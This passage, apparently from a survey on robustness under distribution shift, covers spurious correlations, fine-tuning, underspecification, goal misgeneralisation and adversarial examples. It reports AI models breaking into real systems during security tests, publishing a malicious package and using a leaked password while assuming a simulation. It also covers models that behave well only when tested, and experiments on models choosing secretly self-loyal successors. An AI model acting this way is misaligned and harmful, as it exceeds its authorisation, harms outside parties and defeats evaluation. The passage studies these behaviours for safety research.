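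Each method gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected different images, and the combined model got most of both sets right. This supports the idea that they fix different problems, but the separation isn't perfect, because the last layer was retrained on labelled images from outside the reference distribution and may also have learned something about later years.

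They also tried replacing the biased labels. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model can therefore score well overall by classifying men as non-blond, even though it gets the few blond men wrong. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave it little effective robustness on the combination of gender and hair colour, out of four, that it classified least accurately.

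The researchers then made a dataset of 64 images. They started with 32 photos of women and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. A mask kept the rest of each photo unchanged. Each face appeared once in each class, so age, pose and hairstyle could not predict the label.

CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. It was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset, even though the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they were far less accurate, even with many more images, and generalized less well from women to men. Pretraining had helped CLIP generalize to men, while the edited pairs had taught it which feature mattered.

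A developer using this method has to know what the label should depend on, but doesn't need to list everything it should not depend on. This is easy for hair colour but would be much harder for a tumour, because an editor would have to add or remove the disease without changing anything else. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women, without editing, also produced a robust model, though it worked less well.

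### Learning from a few counterexamples

Language models at first seem to contradict the claim that pretraining can't overcome biased labels. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, and it usually does when the two share most of their words. The HANS test set has pairs that break this pattern, such as "The vet who treated the dog saw the cat" and "The dog saw the cat".

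The researchers also trained models on the QQP dataset to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. They tested these models on PAWS, which has pairs such as "Why do cats chase dogs?" and "Why do dogs chase cats?". The table gives accuracy on all four sets.

| Model | MNLI (reference) | HANS (shifted) | QQP (reference) | PAWS (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
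| BERT Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS. Better accuracy on MNLI probably isn't the whole reason, since an older network without this kind of pretraining reached 78.1% on MNLI but only 49.1% on HANS. Pretraining made little difference on PAWS.

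Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to 727 counterexamples in MNLI, about one pair in 540, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. To test this, they removed pairs in which the second sentence didn't follow, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than random guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not hurt performance.

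QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the pattern in PAWS is harder to learn. When the researchers trained models directly on examples from each test set, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging about 21 words compared with 9 in HANS, and a small change in word order can reverse their meaning.

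Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that a shift is close to out-of-support when the labelled data contain very few counterexamples, so pretraining can help the model extrapolate from those few. Consistent with this, pretraining provided some effective robustness when they gave 90% of the labelled photos their class's tint and the other 10% a random tint. They maintain that the benefit is limited and does not solve the problem of bias in the data.

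The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to use in advance, because it gives no threshold for how rare counterexamples must be. The removal experiment also fits the reply poorly, because taking away the counterexamples moved HANS closer to being out-of-support, yet pretraining stopped helping. The model no longer had any labelled examples showing that shared words can mislead. Night photos are different, because a daytime rule based on the animals themselves may still be correct at night. Pretraining therefore seems to help when the labels favour a rule that also works on the new inputs, or when at least a few labels contradict the wrong rule.

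Tu and colleagues improved performance by training on related datasets at the same time, without writing new counterexamples. The model improved mostly because it learned better from the few counterexamples already in its training data.

Biased training data can still harm larger language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on data with a misleading feature. On one instruction-following task, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers gave an average accuracy of 40.1% when the feature affected 10% of the data and 37.1% when it affected 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave 32.9% with the feature at 90%. The largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, by two or three points, with two of the three training methods.

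### Biases learned during pretraining

Web data can also contain misleading correlations. Most photos captioned "polar bear" show snow, so CLIP can match photos to that caption partly by recognising snow. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected wildlife photos to measure how much backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept 45 kinds of animal for which a CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between two backgrounds. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photos with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones.

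The CLIP model used to build the test set recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. That model was bound to do worse on the harder group, because its mistakes determined which photos went into it. But other CLIP models, including those trained on different web data, also lost roughly 9 to 24 percentage points.

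Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The results are more mixed when we compare models with similar accuracy on the easier photos. In the table, names beginning with ViT refer to Transformers for images, and L models are larger than B models.

| Model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
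| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% |

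The ImageNet models lead by zero to about five points in these comparisons, and even that lead is hard to interpret because the test set was designed around CLIP's weaknesses. More importantly, CLIP has no lead here, whereas on sketches it far outperforms ImageNet models with the same reference accuracy.

Increasing the LAION data from 400 million pairs to 2 billion reduced the ViT-B/16 model's drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while training the same network on the filtered DFN data reduced it to 14.4. Part of that gain reflects a more accurate model, since the DFN model scored about the same as OpenAI's larger network on both groups of photos. Wang and colleagues report that filtering still helps when they measure effective robustness.

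*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain the whole drop on CounterAnimal. An animal in a tree may also be smaller or partly hidden. Test sets that place the same animals on different backgrounds avoid this problem. In one such test, reported in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% on land. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) takes a similar approach with 33 classes, from chimpanzees to dishwashers, each shown in settings such as snow, forest and desert.

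*From What to How* (2025) searched more widely and found over 220 cases in which CLIP relied on something other than the intended object, including misleading visual features, text within the image and ambiguous names such as "crane". CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual features, but less robust to text and ambiguous names. The result for visual features appears to contradict the results on CounterAnimal, but the two tests used different features. The search included 50 known artefacts of an existing dataset, while CounterAnimal consists of backgrounds chosen because they confused CLIP. A model's ranking can therefore depend on which model's weaknesses were used to build the test.

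*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, uses CounterAnimal's photos with typical backgrounds for training and its photos with unusual backgrounds for testing.

Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that CLIP's training method leads it to rely on a background that is prominent and strongly correlated with the caption. To check this, they fine-tuned CLIP on images in which 80% of each class had the same background colour. Training on captions made it no more robust than training on class labels, even when the captions named the colour.

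Biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hadi Salman and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. Adding a tennis ball to a photo affected this network's answers far more than those of a network trained from scratch. The logistic regression theorem allows for this, because fine-tuning doesn't correct the weight that pretraining gave tennis balls if they never vary in the labelled data.

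### How fine-tuning can distort good features

A model can still fail even with unbiased labels and good pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on new inputs that the pretrained features would have handled. This happens because full fine-tuning trains a new last layer and the features beneath it at the same time.

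Take a network with two inputs and one feature. Its prediction is

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights and v is the new last layer. Suppose that the correct answer is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ and that pretraining has found b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8. These are in exactly the right proportion, so v = 2 would make every prediction correct. In the labelled data, however, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing trains only v. Fitting the labelled data requires v · 0.6 = 1.2, so v = 2. The weight on x₂ is then 2 · 0.8 = 1.6, which is also correct.

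Full fine-tuning, starting from, say, v = 0, changes both v and b₁, while b₂ stays at 0.8 because x₂ never varies. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −0.36. Combined with v · b₁ = 1.2, this gives v ≈ 1.02 and b₁ ≈ 1.18. The network fits the labelled data perfectly, but its weight on x₂ is 1.02 · 0.8 ≈ 0.81, about half the correct value. Because b₁ grew, v stopped growing before it was large enough to give x₂ the correct weight with b₂ unchanged.

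In logistic regression, the weights outside the labelled data's subspace keep their pretrained values, so the classifier's response to features outside that subspace doesn't change. Here b₂ also keeps its pretrained value, but the last layer that multiplies it has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features and a randomly initialised last layer, this kind of error persists throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

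They propose linear probing first to find a good last layer, then full fine-tuning from there. In the example, fine-tuning would start at v = 2, where the error is already zero, so nothing needs to change. The table compares the three methods on six shifts.

| Labelled data | Shifted data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photos of the same classes from another dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
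| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close remake | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of the same classes | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | New subtypes of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photos, clipart and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

Across shifted test sets that included four ImageNet shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, linear probing 66.2%, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning 68.9%. On reference data, the averages were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%, respectively. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two test sets most like the labelled data. It could also beat linear probing when the pretrained features were poorer.

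The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. The theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of reference images more than those of shifted images. On Living-17 it did, but only by about 13% (an average change of 0.0188 versus 0.0167). Probing first reduced both changes to about 0.001. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning changes the features less when it starts from a good last layer, but such a large reduction could also help for other reasons.

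### Robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the labelled data. In pretrained models, it rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining helped much more on renditions than on ImageNet-V2. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

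During the decline, accuracy kept rising on both the reference and the shifted data, but it rose more slowly on the shifted data than the trend for ordinary models would predict.

Partway through fine-tuning, pretrained models also made unusual predictions. Of the ImageNet photos that every ordinary model got wrong, the best pretrained model at its peak classified 10% correctly. These 237 photos came from 198 classes and had no visible pattern.

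Forgetting the pretraining data does not seem to explain the decline in effective robustness. As a network pretrained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photos back into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. Training on harder examples raised peak effective robustness but lowered final accuracy, and no schedule the researchers tried avoided this trade-off.

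Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation either. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and decline when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, and linear probing also removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. Probing may preserve more accuracy under shift than full fine-tuning, but the new last layer can still rely on whatever predicts the reference labels. In the experiments with artificial shifts, probing before fine-tuning gave no extra effective robustness when the labels were biased.

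How long to fine-tune depends on where the robustness comes from. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model needed the extra passes to learn the rare counterexamples in the labelled data. When robustness comes from pretraining, long fine-tuning can reduce it. In both cases, reference accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop.

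### Averaging the weights

Another remedy keeps the model from before fine-tuning and combines it with the fine-tuned one. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues average the two sets of weights,

w_average = (1 − α) · w_zero-shot + α · w_fine-tuned,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that such averages improve robustness, sometimes without lowering reference accuracy. They also point out that averaging can help when the labels are biased, because the zero-shot model never learned from those labels.

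In the example of sofas and lawns, the pretrained weights were (−0.5, 2) and the fine-tuned weights were (1.39, 2). Averaging them equally gives (0.44, 2). The classifier still mistakes a cat on a lawn by day for a dog, since it has no better daytime feature, but the probability it gives "dog" drops from 80% to 61%. For the cat on the lawn at night, the probability it gives "cat" rises from 65% to 83%.

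The best value of α depends on the shift and can't be found from labelled reference data. Averaging also brings back the zero-shot model's biases. If CLIP has learned from the web to associate polar bears with snow, moving the weights closer to CLIP's original ones could make the model worse at recognising a polar bear on grass.

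## When the training data leave the intended behaviour open

CelebA contains a few blond men and MNLI a few hundred counterexamples, so a model trained on either has some evidence against the wrong rule. Other training sets contain no such evidence, for example if every labelled cat is on a sofa and every labelled dog is on a lawn. A pretrained network may then represent both the animal and the setting well, but the labels don't show which one it should use to classify the image.

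### Rules that fit the labels equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out reference data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write the set of such models as

F_ε = {f in F : error(f, reference) ≤ ε},

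where F contains every model the procedure could produce and ε is a small tolerance. In the example, even ε = 0 leaves both "cat" and "animal on a sofa" in the set. A million more photos from the same source wouldn't remove either rule, because the two agree on all of them.

With an ordinary spurious correlation, the misleading feature improves reference accuracy. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a classifier that uses the marks can be more accurate on clinic photos than one that ignores them. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule would score as well as the wrong one, so something other than accuracy determines which one the model learns.

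To test whether training data leave the intended behaviour open, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In every application they studied, from medical images to language, the networks had about the same reference accuracy but performed differently under shift. If the labels had forced a wrong rule, all the networks should have had the same defect.

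However, networks trained from different seeds may agree even when the labels fit more than one rule. Training tends to produce simple rules, so every network may learn the same wrong one.

### The coin and the wall

The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

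When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the wall. This happened regardless of the random seed. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that, on the training levels, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are the same function, so any behaviour that earns one earns the other. In one test level, its agent kept jumping against the wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

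Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts competently but seems to pursue something other than the intended reward. If the agent earns little reward because it acts incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalise instead.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) explains why the distinction matters for pretraining, using the example of an agent that plans ahead. The agent uses one model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to predict how much reward each outcome would bring. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is wrong, the agent becomes better at reaching the wrong goal. Pretraining that teaches an agent how the world works could therefore make this failure worse.

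A little variety in training can remove the ambiguity. The coin agent did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But the amount needed varies. When Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area of a maze where a piece of cheese could appear, starting from the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

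In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then tested on a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes fit both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which goal the developer intended.

### The robot and the vase

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers can't remove all such ambiguity in advance. His example is a robot that learns to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients, then one day finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or unimportant, and the robot's training data are consistent with all three.

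A developer could add vases to the training data, but the next unfamiliar object would raise the same problem. Covering every situation seems impossible for a robot that works in ordinary homes, and the world will change after training ends. Plaut also considers constant human supervision, but thinks people would be too few and often too slow to check every action. An AI supervisor might misgeneralise in the same way as the robot.

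He concludes that the robot should recognise when it is uncertain, ask for help, and do something safe until help comes. Plaut and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand control to a mentor that knew the right goal. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that those methods were built to find less subtle changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

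Two simple methods did best. One asked for help when the agent gave no action a high probability. The other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that the second works only because running to the wall does no harm. A robot that waits to see whether it is making progress may break the vase before it asks for help.

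### What human text adds

The CoinRun agents learned only from the game. A robot built on a pretrained language model would also have learned from text in which people mind very much about their vases. Bayes' rule shows how this could settle a question that the task data leave open. For two rules A and B,

P(A given data) / P(B given data) = [P(data given A) / P(data given B)] · [P(A) / P(B)].

If both rules predict the task data equally well, the first bracket is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds in the second bracket. Suppose pretraining makes "leave vases intact" 99 times as probable as "ignore vases". After training on a thousand examples of making coffee on an empty worktop, the odds are still 99 to 1. All three options remain compatible with the training, as Plaut says, but they needn't be equally likely.

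Pretraining can teach a robot much of what people want without saying so, such as not breaking ordinary vases. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to clean the kitchen, which should know not to mix bleach and ammonia. Plenty of text warns against it. But the paper also points out that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and no web page is likely to hold that building's schedule. General knowledge can't supply such local facts, so the robot would still sometimes have to ask.

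Networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, so we need experiments to find out whether pretraining text steers behaviour in this way. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI, then gave them 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers generated documents about AI systems in scenarios similar to those in the first group of questions, and added these documents to some of the training sets. They generated none for the second group.

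| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so training on ordinary web text had given this model only a weak preference for the right action. This is evidence against the idea that human text supplies the missing values by default, at least in models of this size. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, had a far larger effect than removing the text about AI.

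The preference also persisted after later training. After the same fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The bad examples had no such lasting effect when spread throughout pretraining, and that model ended up less misaligned than the one with ordinary text.

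The second group of questions shows that the effect isn't limited to scenarios the documents described. But both groups came from writing on AI safety and dealt with much the same dangers, such as deception and seeking power. In the terms used for images, there was still domain contamination, so the 6% is weak evidence about dilemmas that no one has thought to write about. The model also only had to pick one of two answers in each scenario. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

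A prior is also of little use if it keeps changing. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems whose answers counted upwards, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. These examples fit two rules, doing the arithmetic and continuing the count. The next question might be 68 − 60, which a model following the first rule answers with 8 and a model following the second answers with 4.

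The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 did the sum 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, never after 2.19 trillion, and 82% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. The effects of fine-tuning jumped similarly between checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in pretraining). Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to give misaligned answers on other subjects, and others slightly less likely.

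Wen and colleagues suspect that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which rule the model follows. To test this, they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on chosen subsets of the original data. One subset came from data that had favoured doing the sum in the original run, and another from data that had favoured continuing the count. The model consistently followed the corresponding rule when trained on either subset, but kept switching between the two rules when trained on randomly chosen data.

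The examples in the prompt were the same for every subset, so the result is direct evidence that pretraining data can determine how a model resolves an ambiguity. But the experiment was small, covering one model and one pattern, and the researchers used that same pattern to choose the data and to measure the effect. They haven't shown that picking data in advance could make a model treat vases properly.

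### Using unlabelled data to find the question

Lee and colleagues use unlabelled data to find rules that fit the labels but make different predictions on the new inputs. A person can then choose between these rules, instead of relying on the unlabelled data to favour the right one.

Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, training minimises

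The heads are trained to minimise (error of each head on labelled data) + λ₁ · (mutual information between heads on new data) + λ₂ · (imbalance of each head's answers on new data).

The first term makes every head fit the labels. The last term stops a head from making the same prediction for every new input. Mutual information measures how much information one head's prediction gives about the other's, and penalising it pushes the heads towards different features.

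Suppose the labelled photos show cats only on sofas and dogs only on lawns, while the new photos contain all four combinations equally often. If both heads classify the new photos by the animal, one head's answer determines the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first, so constant disagreement does not lower it. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, each answer reveals nothing about the other, and the mutual information is zero.

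The developer then labels a few of the new photos on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies them correctly. One labelled photo of a dog on a sofa could be enough to choose the right head.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled water bird was on water and every labelled land bird was on land. DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. With four labels from the new data, it beat two other methods that used 128.

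DivDis did less well on CelebA, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. Rival methods reached up to 81.1% when tuned with labels for gender as well as hair colour, but at most 40.6% without the gender labels. On tumour slides from a new hospital in Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, higher than the self-training methods it was compared with but about a point below what Sagawa and colleagues had achieved by pretraining on unlabelled slides.

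The method needs inputs from the new domain in advance because its heads must agree on the labelled data and can differ only on other inputs. Those inputs also have to break the correlation between animal and background. If 90% of the cats in the new photos were still on sofas and 90% of the dogs still on lawns, the animal rule and the background rule would have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, and the penalty would push the heads away from the pair of rules that the developer needs to compare.

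The coffee robot's developer wouldn't have to think of vases, since recordings from a few hundred kitchens would probably include some. This partly answers Plaut's worry about objects nobody foresaw. The recordings wouldn't help with things that appear only after they were made, or with situations too dangerous to record.

### From tests to real consequences

The most important of those situations may be the first time an AI system can do serious and irreversible damage. Developers can't collect examples of how it behaves in that situation without running the risk they want to assess. They can test it in a simulation or with the dangerous options blocked, but then they have to assume it will behave the same way when the options are real. Ngo and colleagues add that a capable model may be able to tell a test from real use, and may behave well only in the test.

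Some AI safety researchers describe this as a high-level distribution shift. The model's broader circumstances change, but the basic workings of the world stay the same, so the model remains competent. A model that has always kept honest accounts might commit fraud once it could get away with it. One that learned to maximise a company's profit might keep doing so during a national emergency.

One objection to this description is that the danger need not start with a change in the inputs. A model could stay in the same environment throughout training and become capable enough to find an option that had always been available. Humans, for example, became dangerous to other species through abilities that evolved in their original environment, and changed that environment afterwards. A related objection is that everything in the real world undergoes some distribution shift all the time, so the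 term does little to narrow down what to worry about.

That is a strong objection to treating coverage as the main safeguard. Measuring how familiar the inputs are would not detect a model that has found a new use for familiar ones. The term is still useful for describing the limits of a developer's evidence. Plaut, who defines alignment by behaviour, regards the move from supervised to unsupervised operation as the shift that matters, because a developer has seen good behaviour only under supervision. The developer has no examples of behaviour after the shift, whether a new circumstance or a new ability caused it.

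### Models that took the internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

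The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package on PyPI, the open online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

That conclusion had usually been right in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. The commands, web pages and error messages looked familiar, but the consequences had changed, and so the right thing to do had changed too.

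Missing knowledge can't explain what happened. At one point the model noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model in the incident had clearly said so at about 1% of its steps.

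Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to models believing they were in a simulation. The later assessment found that the behaviour went beyond an honest mistake and showed what Anthropic calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when told unambiguously that the host was live.

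Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of instructions that left the intended behaviour open. The prompt did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and its name matched the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

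Feedback on such cases seems to help, as the 2% of randomly placed coins did. Anthropic deliberately made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5. In simulated tests, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

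When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In each of their harmful runs, the newer models had first correctly concluded that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore can't tell from these runs how often the newer models would do the same on the real internet. It has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. None of its earlier security tests had combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet in this way, and the company expects that other gaps remain.

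## Inputs chosen by an attacker

The shifts so far had causes unrelated to the model, such as nightfall or a new slide scanner. An attacker instead studies a finished model and picks inputs on which it fails. The shift then depends on the classifier, whereas the argument for accuracy on the line requires the two to be independent.

Average coverage is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one in a billion of the possible small changes to a photo of a cat makes a classifier fail to recognise it. Random noise would almost never expose the error, but an attacker can search for it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a model can generalise well in the ordinary sense and still have such failures, as long as they make up a tiny share of naturally occurring inputs. Counting the altered photo's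 neighbours in the pretraining data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the photo is almost identical to the original and has nearly the same neighbours.

### Measuring robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers usually limit how much any single pixel may change. For a classifier f and a limit ε,

robust error = P(some x′ has f(x′) ≠ y, with every pixel of x′ within ε of the same pixel of x).

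Robust accuracy is 1 minus this error. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker can change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 of its 255 steps, and people often can't see the difference.

Nobody can check every allowed change to an image, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this count gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

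Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a network with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had zero accuracy under attack. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to be hard for it to classify. This raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 87.3%. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a similar network, it fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. This gap suggested that the network had too few training examples.

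### Why robustness can need more data

To study this, Schmidt and colleagues used the same model of two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions that can explain accuracy on the line. Under the worst allowed change, a linear classifier's probit-scaled accuracy falls from θ·μ / σ to

(θ·μ − ε · Σ|θᵢ|) / σ,

where the sum adds up the sizes of all the classifier's weights. Many small, useless weights hardly affect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can exploit every one of them.

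An invented example has a million dimensions, centres whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, a spread of 31.6 and a limit ε of 0.2. Each coordinate alone carries almost no information about the class, but a perfect classifier could combine them and make almost no errors, even under attack. The classifier here learns by averaging its examples after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The table gives its approximate errors, calculated from the formulas.

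| Labelled examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 40 | Nearly 0% | 12% |
| 100 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

With ten examples, the classifier looks almost perfect on ordinary inputs, yet an attacker can make it fail on nearly all of them.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. They let the spread grow with the dimension d so that the ordinary task doesn't become easier. Every learning method needs at least this many examples for robustness, up to a factor of log d. This lower bound holds even if the attacker doesn't know the classifier, because the proof uses a single fixed change for each class.

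However, the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes any small change, so robustness needs no more examples than ordinary accuracy. They suggest this is why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, were much easier to defend than the photos in CIFAR-10.

### Replacing the missing labels with guesses

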